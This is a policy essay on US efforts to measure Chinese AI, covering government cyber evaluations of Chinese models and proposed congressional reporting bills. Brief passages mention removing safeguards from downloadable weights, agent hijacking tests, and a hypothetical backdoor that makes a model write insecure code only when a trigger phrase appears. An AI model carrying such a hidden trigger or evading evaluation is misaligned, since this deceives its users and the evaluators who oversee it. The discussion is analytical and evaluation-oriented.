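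CAISI also turned off some of the American models' safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full capabilities. The public doesn't get those versions, and Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. So the table reasonably compares what the two countries' developers can build, but it is a poor guide to what a criminal can use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building attacks, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the remaining safeguards. A criminal may therefore find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

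### Kimi K3 and a number that moved

CAISI tested the next important Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model and before the date by which it had promised to release the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the evaluators could run only a few cyber tests.

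In one test, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence. The network also had no defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts.

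Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The UK AISI and CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier that month. The difference is nearly three times CAISI's stated margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluators may have changed the settings or run more attempts. Kimi K3 ranks ahead of GLM-5.2 either way, but its lead is eight points using the 24% figure and almost eleven using the 21.4% figure. The Pentagon's satellite counts were also inconsistent. Outsiders can only guess why those counts differ, but anyone with enough computing power could run GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench again.

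### Checking the gap against other measures

UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it was only as good as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This is good evidence for CAISI's figure, though the two organizations work together and may share methods.

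Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, provides a more independent check. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's own index of cyber ability and places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

| Estimate from | Chinese model | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, as reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
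| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

UK AISI and Barry compare open models with closed ones. This currently approximates a comparison between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. That would change if an American company released a leading open-weight model or a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

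The estimates consistently put China months behind, not years, but they vary too much to show whether the cyber gap is widening or narrowing. Taken literally, CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 in June and Barry's of six to seven for GLM-5.3 in August would mean that China had lost ground, but the choice of tasks could easily explain the difference. GLM-5.3 was certainly a large improvement on its predecessor. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled.

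The committees' claim about cybersecurity therefore has mixed support. The chairmen seem to cite an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which describes GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the kind Anthropic first saw in Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, so if the two models are equals, the lag is under six months. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview. The chairmen have a better case for saying that a six-month lag is no longer safe, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to break into a particular network, even if better models exist.

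Other testers have reached quite different conclusions from narrower tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in software. CAISI's ExploitBench instead measures how well a model can build an attack on a known flaw. A model could be good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them.

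### Who runs the tests

Testing leaves less room for political judgement, but officials still choose what to test and how to describe the results. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as one of "American vs. adversary AI". His department promotes American AI, so it had a reason to make Chinese models look bad, whereas the Pentagon has an incentive to make Chinese forces look strong.

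CAISI's later results are evidence that it doesn't simply give such officials what they want. It reported a smaller lag for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It criticized DeepSeek's security in 2025, but later found that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent with access to email and documents.

The centre's independence has since become more doubtful. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to move three senior officials there. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's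 budget. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The same article says that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is too broad for CAISI's work on China, because it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. As of early December, however, its news page listed no later evaluation of a Chinese model. CAISI tests Chinese models under a presidential action plan, which a president can change more easily than the Pentagon can ignore a law. This is one reason some members of Congress want to require a regular report on Chinese AI.

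### What a test can't show

The great advantage of a test is that critics can check it by running another. Within seven weeks of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, Anthropic, the Japanese institute and a private company called Irregular had all published their own tests. Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If CAISI had invented GLM-5.3's abilities, these testers would probably have noticed. Nobody without access to classified information can check the Pentagon's count of Chinese warheads in this way.

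But evaluators can test only the models they can get. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. A delay that short hardly matters for a yearly assessment, but a permanent one would. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American tests would show China falling behind even if its best models were improving as fast as before.

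CAISI's comparison is uneven because it has less access to Chinese models. It could include Mythos Preview, which most of the public couldn't use, because Anthropic cooperated, but it has no such access to models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. If those models are much better than the ones Chinese companies release, CAISI overestimates the American lead.

A benchmark score for GLM-5.2 also doesn't show what the PLA has done with the model. The PLA could train a model further on secret data, or connect it to sensors and weapons, without outsiders knowing. The committees' report has an annex on Z.ai and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, a subject on which documents and intelligence are more useful than benchmarks. The Pentagon also reported that several of China's unmanned systems still relied heavily on human operators, which tests of language models can't reveal.

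The committees also warn that a model's behaviour may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. An evaluator who never used the phrase would see nothing wrong, and examining the model's weights might not reveal the behaviour either.

Testing a model's abilities also doesn't show how it was trained. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was a "distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. CAISI's scores can't confirm or rule this out, because GLM-5.2 was weaker than both American models on most of the benchmarks, as one would expect of either an imperfect copy or an independent model made with fewer chips.

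The origin of these abilities matters a great deal for forecasts. If Chinese companies depend on copying, they will find it hard to overtake the models they copy, and American companies could slow them by blocking the accounts they use. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag might grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls, the state of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If Chinese companies developed most of these abilities themselves, blocking accounts would make little difference.

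Finally, CAISI's tests of a model's weights can't show how many copies of it China can run. One copy of GLM-5.3 can attack one network at a time, but a government with enough accelerators could run thousands of copies. The Pentagon's figures on chips lack sources, but they are an attempt to estimate that number.

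## Bills that would require an annual report on Chinese AI

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require the US government to report on Chinese AI. The most detailed is the China AI Power Report Act, which has a House and a Senate version. Other proposals would add AI to the China Military Power Report or assign the State Department a one-time review.

### Two versions of one bill

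The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), or H.R. 6275, would require the Secretary of Commerce to report on China's advanced AI within 180 days of the bill becoming law, "and annually thereafter for 3 years". This seems to mean four reports in all. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first would be due in mid-2027 and the last in mid-2030. Delegate James Moylan of Guam, a Republican, introduced the House version on November 21, 2025, with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor.

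Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, the *China AI Power Report Act*, in August 2026. It has the same timetable as the House bill and nearly the same contents, but the Secretary of State would be a joint author of the report. The report would go to seven congressional committees, including both intelligence committees, while the House version would go only to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee export controls. Neither list includes the armed services committees, which receive the military report.

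The senators also removed the word "leading" in several places. Under the House bill, Commerce would assess "leading" Chinese chip designers and factories, but the Senate bill has no such limit. Taken literally, it would require Commerce to assess every Chinese company that designs AI chips, which is a lot of work for companies that may hardly matter. But the senators also told the two departments to reuse existing government assessments where they can, so Commerce could use CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

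### What the departments would have to cover

The Senate bill has 16 numbered subjects, some with more than a dozen items under them. The table groups the main ones.

| Group | Examples of what the departments would report |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and factories | The speed, memory and cost of Chinese AI chips; yearly output; the share of chips that come out of the factory working; where the factory's machines came from |
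| Models | Size, benchmark scores, and use by the PLA, the surveillance system and six other sectors |
| Training compute | The number of calculations used to train each model, and how its developer got the chips |
| Cyber and biological capability | How far a model has advanced abilities in hacking and knowledge of virology |
| Automation of AI research | Whether a model can substantially automate or speed up AI research |
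| Data centres | Location, energy use and computing capacity, with details on the five most capable Chinese organizations |
| Funding | National, provincial and city spending, subsidies, and foreign investment by country |
| Safety rules | Laws and censorship, developers' duties to inform the government, and efforts to prevent loss of control of AI systems |
| Export controls | Smuggled chips, remote use of foreign computers, and loopholes in American rules |

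The rest of the list covers academic research, AI applications, humanoid robots and China's efforts to shape international technical standards.

Some of this information would be new. CAISI's recent work on Chinese models has concentrated on hacking, but the departments would also have to compare Chinese and American models on biology and on automating AI research. In the safety section, they would have to describe what Chinese authorities do about dangerous AI, which could correct or confirm the impression that China has no interest in the subject. Other items look very hard to find out, such as the total number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that each model processes worldwide.

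Both bills would also require the report to present all its statistics on Chinese AI alongside figures for the United States and its partners, "where applicable". This would fix an old fault of public threat reports, the lack of such comparisons. Critics wanted them in *Soviet Military Power* in 1981, and Congress did not ask for them when it created the China Military Power Report.

Commerce would still have a lot of freedom in choosing the comparison. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. The United States looks weak if Commerce counts chips by where they are made, and dominant if it counts them by who designed them. The bills mention production numbers for the United States and "partner" countries, so Commerce could give both counts.

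Each report would also have to show trends over at least five years for chip factories, chipmaking machines and design software. If the authors changed their method, they would presumably recalculate the earlier years, and readers could compare the new series with the old one. Such a comparison would have helped with the Pentagon's estimates of Chinese military spending, which changed between editions without explanation. But neither bill would require the authors to explain such changes, give error ranges or describe their methods.

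### What would have to be unclassified

Under both bills, the report "shall be submitted in unclassified form and may contain a classified annex". Neither bill requires anyone to publish the unclassified part, although a committee that received it could.

The authors could put most subjects in the annex, but three things would have to be in the unclassified part:

- the number of AI chips that leading Chinese companies made in the past year
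- a projection of AI chip production for the coming year, with the factories that would make them
- how far Chinese AI technology, including models and robots, has spread to other countries.

None of these is about how capable Chinese models are, whether they can help with cyberattacks, or how the PLA uses them. The authors could keep all of that secret and still comply.

The senators weakened even this guarantee by making the three items "subject to the appropriate treatment of classified information and protection of sources and methods". The exception is reasonable, because an exact production figure for Huawei might reveal that someone inside the company was passing on its records. But it could also let the departments leave out a number that was merely awkward. The House bill has no such exception. The senators did add a briefing for the committees, with classified and unclassified parts,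 within 90 days of each report.

The bills also don't specify how to count chips. Each Huawei 910C accelerator contains two dies, so a count of dies would be twice a count of accelerators, and either could be an honest count of the "integrated circuits" China made. Switching from one rule to the other would make China's output appear to double or halve.

The projections would be easier to check for accuracy than most in the military report, because each would have a quantity and a date. Across the four reports, later ones would cover the outcomes of two or three projections, depending on whether "year" means a calendar year or the 12 months around each report. But the same departments would estimate those outcomes, and neither bill would require them to compare the estimates with their projections.

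### How export controls shape the contents

Moylan stated the report's purpose in the House bill, which opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that export controls on AI must be "dynamic and adaptive" and that Congress needs to be informed so that it can update them. The senators left this statement out, and Moylan also dropped it when he offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

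Removing the statement hardly changed the contents. In all three texts, nine of the 16 subjects are about chips, the machines and software for making them, computing capacity, or export controls. The report would have to cover 14 classes of chipmaking equipment, including cleaning systems and lasers. The PLA's use of a model is one entry in a list of eight sectors that also includes education and healthcare.

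This list is useful for deciding which machines to keep out of China, but less useful for judging how dangerous Chinese AI is. If a Chinese company found a way to train a given model with half the computing power, it could train two such models with the chips it already had, but the number of chips China made wouldn't change. The departments would have to cover advances in algorithms elsewhere in the report, but not in the part that must be unclassified.

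The final subject is the effectiveness of American export controls. The report would have to identify loopholes and recommend action "to strengthen export controls and enforcement". It would not have to consider whether some controls should be loosened, or what the controls cost American companies. Congress similarly presupposed part of the answer in 1999, when it asked the Pentagon about Chinese strategy. However, the report would also have to describe China's progress in replacing controlled technology with its own, which critics of export controls often cite as a reason to relax them.

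Commerce would be judging its own work, since its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export controls. It's hard to predict whether this would make its estimates too high or too low. A high estimate of smuggled chips would suggest the bureau had failed, but would also help it ask for more staff. A low estimate of Chinese production would suggest the controls were working. Adding the State Department as an author might help a little, if its officials were willing to argue with Commerce's.

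An accurate count of the AI chips China makes would not settle the debate over export controls either. If China makes few, supporters can credit the controls, while opponents can argue that China badly wants American chips and would pay well for them. If China makes many, supporters can ask for tighter controls and opponents can call the controls pointless.

### Adding AI to the military report

Some members of Congress have tried to expand the existing report. In June 2023, Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin proposed adding a part on emerging technology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) would have required the Secretary of Defense to assess at least five technologies connected with the PLA and at least ten Chinese organizations in each.

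That makes at least 50 organizations, with four questions about each. Three questions concern American involvement: whether the organization buys parts from American suppliers, imports technology that the United States controls, or has American investors. The fourth is about its links to the PLA and Chinese state programmes. The answers would help in writing sanctions or investment rules, but they wouldn't show how good the technology is. Gallagher also didn't name AI, so the Secretary could have chosen five other fields.

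Representative Carlos Gimenez of Florida proposed almost the same text in April 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8038* (2024) would have made the Secretary of State a joint author of the report and added the foreign affairs committees to a definition of the "appropriate" committees. The definition has no effect because the rest of the amendment never uses the term. Those committees already receive the military report anyway.

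Gallagher's version was probably not yet law when Gimenez proposed this, since he would otherwise have had little reason to propose it. But at least part of the idea has since appeared in the military report. The 2025 edition includes a special topic called "Emerging Technological Developments", the same phrase that Gallagher and Gimenez used.

The March proposal from With Honor Action (2026) goes much further. It would require the Pentagon to assess China's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), including the most relevant organizations, researchers, data centres and energy projects. The Pentagon would also have to assess ways to detect and disrupt advanced Chinese AI projects.

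Publishing an assessment of how to disrupt Chinese projects would show China what to protect, so the Pentagon would almost certainly put it in the classified version of the report. The proposal doesn't specify what would have to be public, and the public might learn less about Chinese AI from this long list than from the three items in the China AI Power Report Act. One item is about American AI developers rather than China, and would require the Pentagon to assess how well they protect their systems from theft.

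Under the proposal, a system would qualify as AGI if it matched humans in "most cognitive tasks of economic value", or if the Secretary of Defense designated it as AGI because it could substantially change the strategic balance between the two countries. Under the second definition, a system that was very good at hacking and nothing else could count. The Secretary could also announce that China had AGI, or decline to, without any new test result.

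Another proposal in the same letter, for the Pentagon's AI office, defines AGI differently, as matching or exceeding human *experts* across a wide variety of domains. A Chinese model could therefore be AGI in the military report but not in the AI office's work. In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, that would change the same law on the AI office as this proposal and begins in nearly the same words.

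Any addition to the military report also depends on the report continuing, and the current requirement ends on January 31, 2027.

Congress has already ordered a different report on rivals' AI. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to assess where adversaries' AI is heading, including their pursuit of AGI. The committee's report to Congress is also due by January 31, 2027. The act doesn't name China, but Basumallik and colleagues think it is probably the main subject.

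They have doubts about how good the report will be. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon had until April 1 to set up the committee, but by the end of June 2026 there was no public evidence that it had. The committee closes at the end of 2027, so its report is not a substitute for an annual one.

### A review by the State Department

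The House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, has proposed that the State Department review China's AI development. According to Dang, in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*, the department would have to report within 180 days of the enactment of its fiscal 2027 spending bill. The report would name the leading Chinese companies and compare Chinese and American systems over the same period.

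The committee was mostly interested in whether Chinese AI can do research and improve itself without human help. It wanted the department to measure this with "independent, publicly available benchmarks". Outsiders could then repeat the tests, though Chinese companies could also train their models on the questions.

The State Department would also compare the two countries' approaches to AI safety, ethics and security risks. The China AI Power Report Act would require its report to describe Chinese safety rules, but not to compare them with American ones. A reader might learn that China has weak rules against loss of control without learning whether American rules are any stronger.

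The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), a separate June amendment from Representative Baumgartner of Washington, would involve the State Department in assessing how foreign adversaries use AI that generates text, images and video. The risks it concerns may have little to do with who has the best model, since propaganda can be made with lesser ones.

The table sets the main proposals side by side.

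| Proposal | Author | Audience | Period | Main contents | Public form | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill (2025) | Commerce | Two committees | Within 180 days, then yearly for three years | 16 subjects, mostly chips and computing | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex; three items must be unclassified | Updating export controls |
| Senate bill (2026) | Commerce and State | Seven committees | Same as the House bill | Nearly the same 16 subjects | Same, but with an exception for secrets | None in the text; the sponsors cite espionage and export controls |
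| Emerging technology amendments (2023 and 2024) | Defense, joined by State in 2024 | Armed services and foreign affairs committees | Yearly, while the military report lasts | Five or more technologies, ten or more organizations in each | Part of the military report, which has classified and unclassified versions | Tracing American parts and money |
| AGI proposal (2026) | Defense | Armed services and foreign affairs committees | Yearly, while the military report lasts | Researchers, projects, energy, detection and disruption | Part of the military report | Competing with China over AGI |
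| State Department review (2026) | State | Congress | Once, within 180 days | Self-improvement, leading companies, safety | Not reported | Comparing the two countries |

### Where the proposals stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the China AI Power Report Act by 47 votes to 0 on January 21, 2026, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). It also approved a bill that day to restrict exports of AI chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, was worried about the Trump administration's plans to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Members could support a report on Chinese AI without agreeing with the administration or each other about what to sell to China.

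Neither version of the act had become law by early December 2026. The quickest way to enact one is probably to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Moylan tried to do in June. Filing an amendment does not mean the House will vote on it, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments to allow.

On December 8, lawmakers published what appears to be the final compromise on the defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including separate acts for the State Department and the intelligence agencies, so it could include a non-military report on Chinese AI. The title on research and development, where Harrigan wanted to put his amendment, has no section on Chinese AI, so any such report would have to be in another part of the bill.

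### Reasons for and against

Husted and Warner introduced their bill with three others that would strengthen export enforcement. One would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring export cases, because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover. IANS quotes Husted as saying that China's strategy has never been to compete "but to steal and exploit". This is an odd thing to say when introducing the bill, because the report it requires is supposed to find out, among other things, how much of China's progress comes from theft.

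Outside supporters give other reasons. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), an endorsement from a group that favours a hard line on China, argues that policymakers are making big decisions on export controls without regular assessments of Chinese AI. The group also hopes that Congress and the executive branch would share one authoritative assessment. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *China AI Power Report Act (H.R.6275)* stresses the parts on the Chinese military's use of AI and on surveillance of Uyghurs. These groups want different information, which helps explain why the list is so long.

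The argument that policymakers know too little about Chinese AI is strong. CAISI tests models when it chooses to, and the Pentagon gave no sources for its most striking numbers on Chinese chips. A report that covered the same subjects each year would at least show when officials had stopped answering a question.

The report seems to face little organized opposition. The closest is opposition to the export controls it would inform. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argues in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should pass without chip controls that could harm the American AI industry. He does not argue against the report, but a defence bill free of unrelated additions could easily leave out both the controls and the report.

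A more practical objection is the workload. Basumallik and colleagues favour keeping Congress informed through briefings and reports, but they advise it to consider how much of officials' time these take. An office that had to describe a whole country's robots, subsidies and cleaning machines might cover them all superficially. A shorter list would probably produce a better report, though dropping any item would disappoint some of the bill's supporters.

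The number of proposals also makes FDD Action's hope for one shared assessment harder to fulfill. If several passed, Commerce, State and the Pentagon could each publish a different account of Chinese AI, with different definitions and dates. That would be confusing, but disagreement can be useful. Separate estimates by the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency helped the public learn in the 1980s that Soviet military spending had slowed.

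## Whether a one-sided report would work for AI

The bills in Congress assume that a government can report on a rival's AI much as the Pentagon reports on the PLA. Kakutani (2025), in *America Needs a “China Tech Power Report”*, argues for this outright. Kakutani, a policy adviser at the Heritage Foundation, wants the Defense and Commerce departments to publish a yearly survey of Chinese technology, modelled on the China Military Power Report and drawing on open sources and declassified intelligence. The argument needs four premises:

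1. China won't disclose enough about its AI for other countries to judge it.
2. The US government can learn things about Chinese AI that the public can't.
3. A regular public estimate improves debate, because people then argue from the same facts.
4. Later editions correct the errors of earlier ones.

Kakutani doesn't discuss corrections, but without them a yearly report would just repeat its mistakes with more authority.

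### Testing the premises

The claim that China won't disclose enough is true of its warheads but only partly true of its AI. Chinese companies publish papers and release model weights, and some now file accounts with stock exchanges. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

Even the Chinese government gives a total for computing power. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count China's AI chips, links to a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip can do at 16-bit precision. If the total is for 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's own estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. An H100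 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so if the total is for 8-bit, it equals only 0.8 million.

China discloses a lot about its AI, but its disclosures are hardest to trust on chips, the main focus of the bills in Congress. DeepSeek wrote that it trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a time. Allen, an AI specialist at CSIS, told the House science committee in 2025 that if DeepSeek had used illegal H100s, it would have had a reason to hide that.

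The US government can probably learn things that the public can't. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that intelligence staff could track the electricity that Chinese data centres use, the scale of chip smuggling and the most important researchers. But the government's best advantage may be its legal power over American companies. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing power available to China is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Its analyst asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers identify their customers, and ChinaTalk wants the government to put it into force. The Senate version of the China AI Power Report Act calls for an estimate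 of remote use, but would give the departments no new power to demand the records.

Better access to information doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate. In June 2025 a senior Commerce official estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and Kakutani cites this as the kind of figure a yearly report could update. ChinaTalk, using data from Epoch AI, counts about 1.25 million Ascend chips since early 2024. If both figures were right, more than a million of those chips would have to come from 2024 and the first months of 2026. The official may have left out chips with dies from TSMC, or forecast too low. An annual report that gave the 200,000 figure without defining what it covered would have made the discrepancy harder to explain.

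Kakutani's argument that shared facts improve debate is strongest for private companies, which make many of the important decisions and can't see classified intelligence. But the disputed figures Kakutani lists differ partly because they measure different things. The estimates of 25,000 and 140,000 are for Nvidia chips smuggled into China, while the estimate of nearly 3 million is for TSMC chips that probably ended up with Huawei. Agreeing on what to count would remove some of the disagreement without new intelligence.

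When several groups rely on the same number, they can also all repeat its errors, as could happen now that FAS relies on the Pentagon for part of its warhead estimate. Estimates of chip smuggling have begun to overlap in a similar way. ChinaTalk built its estimate on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and Epoch AI modelled part of its method on the same work. Still, a number that people can challenge is more useful than the current official language. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI, which seems too vague to be useful.

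The Pentagon has often revised its figures but rarely explained the revisions. In AI, a correction may also arrive too late to matter. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China in 2025 rose by 30% after a single criminal case. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An annual report published in February would have missed both the criminal case and the trade discrepancy, leaving the old figure in place for a year. Late corrections can still show readers how far the agency's estimates tend to miss, and in which direction.

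### What outsiders can see

The Pentagon does best with large objects that take years to build. AI has few of these.

| Object | What outsiders can see | How long it stays relevant | What a count leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile silo | The silo, by satellite | Decades | Whether it holds a missile |
| Warship | The ship, by satellite | Decades | How well the crew would fight |
| Data centre | The building and its power supply | Decades for the building, a few years for the chips | Which chips are inside and who uses them |
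| AI accelerator | Traces in sales, customs and court records | A few years | Where it is and whether it is running |
| Model weights | Everything, if the developer releases them | Often months | How many copies are running |
| Algorithm | The idea, if someone publishes it | Until someone finds a better one | Who else has found it |
| Unreleased model | Almost nothing | Months | Nearly everything |

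Data centres, like missile silos, can be empty. Their location also doesn't show who is using them, whereas a silo in Gansu belongs to the PLA. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. These rentals are legal in the United States. An analyst who counted only chips in China would miss these chips, and wouldn't know how many of the chips in Malaysia to assign to China.

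### Accelerator stock

Analysts can estimate China's stock of AI chips by adding up the chips it gets from every source. ChinaTalk does this in H100 equivalents, converting each type of chip according to its top speed.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
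| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be a proper 90% range only if all four errors went in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out and the range should be narrower. A government could easily make the same mistake, and readers could spot it here only because ChinaTalk published the four estimates behind the total.

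A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from what Chinese AI services need and also arrives at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until they had finished. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

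Chip smuggling is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much of it goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up public allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents and considers detection rates from 10% to 80%, which alone would imply totals from about 3 million down to 375,000. Epoch AI narrows this by also estimating sales on the Chinese grey market, and arrives at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

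Future production is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, writes that Huawei's manufacturer could make several million Ascend dies with less of its capacity if slightly more of its chips worked than the firm forecasts.

These figures go out of date quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If China's stock grew at that rate, a figure based on year-old data, like most in the Pentagon's report, would be a third of the true number when it was published. A figure based on three-month-old data would be about three-quarters of the true number.

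### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Governments like it as a measure because more of it has usually meant a more capable model. Estimating training compute from chips requires further guesses, and each one adds uncertainty.

ChinaTalk's second article assigns about 128,000 of the 2.8 million chips, or 4.6%, to training. It assumes that these chips train models for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, or 2,336 hours each. The table below gives ranges for these figures. The range for the total number of chips is ChinaTalk's, while those for the share used for training and the hours are illustrative, and fairly cautious given how little anyone knows.

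| Quantity | Low | Central | High | High divided by low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million | 2.7 |
| Share in the training pool | 2.5% | 4.6% | 8% | 3.2 |
| Hours of training per chip per year | 1,752 | 2,336 | 2,920 | 1.7 |
| Training, in chip-hours per year | 79 million | About 300 million | 1,121 million | 14 |

The last row exaggerates the uncertainty, because it assumes that all three guesses are low together or high together. If the three errors are independent, one can combine them by squaring the logarithm of each ratio, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting the result back to a ratio. Even then, the ratio between the ends of the range grows from 2.7 to about 5, giving a range of roughly 130 million to 660 million chip-hours.

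Turning chip-hours into calculations would widen the range again, since software never gets the full speed out of a chip. A national total also doesn't show the size of the largest project, which is what matters for the best model. The central figure is about 107 times the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, so China could have trained a hundred such models or put half of the total into a single one.

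Analysts can also start from what developers disclose about each model. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies don't always disclose the compute they used, or even keep track of it. Distillation also weakens the link between compute and ability, because a small model can inherit much of a larger one's skill. After a year, even an accurate figure for one model's training compute is probably of little use for judging what China can do now.

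### Scores of released models

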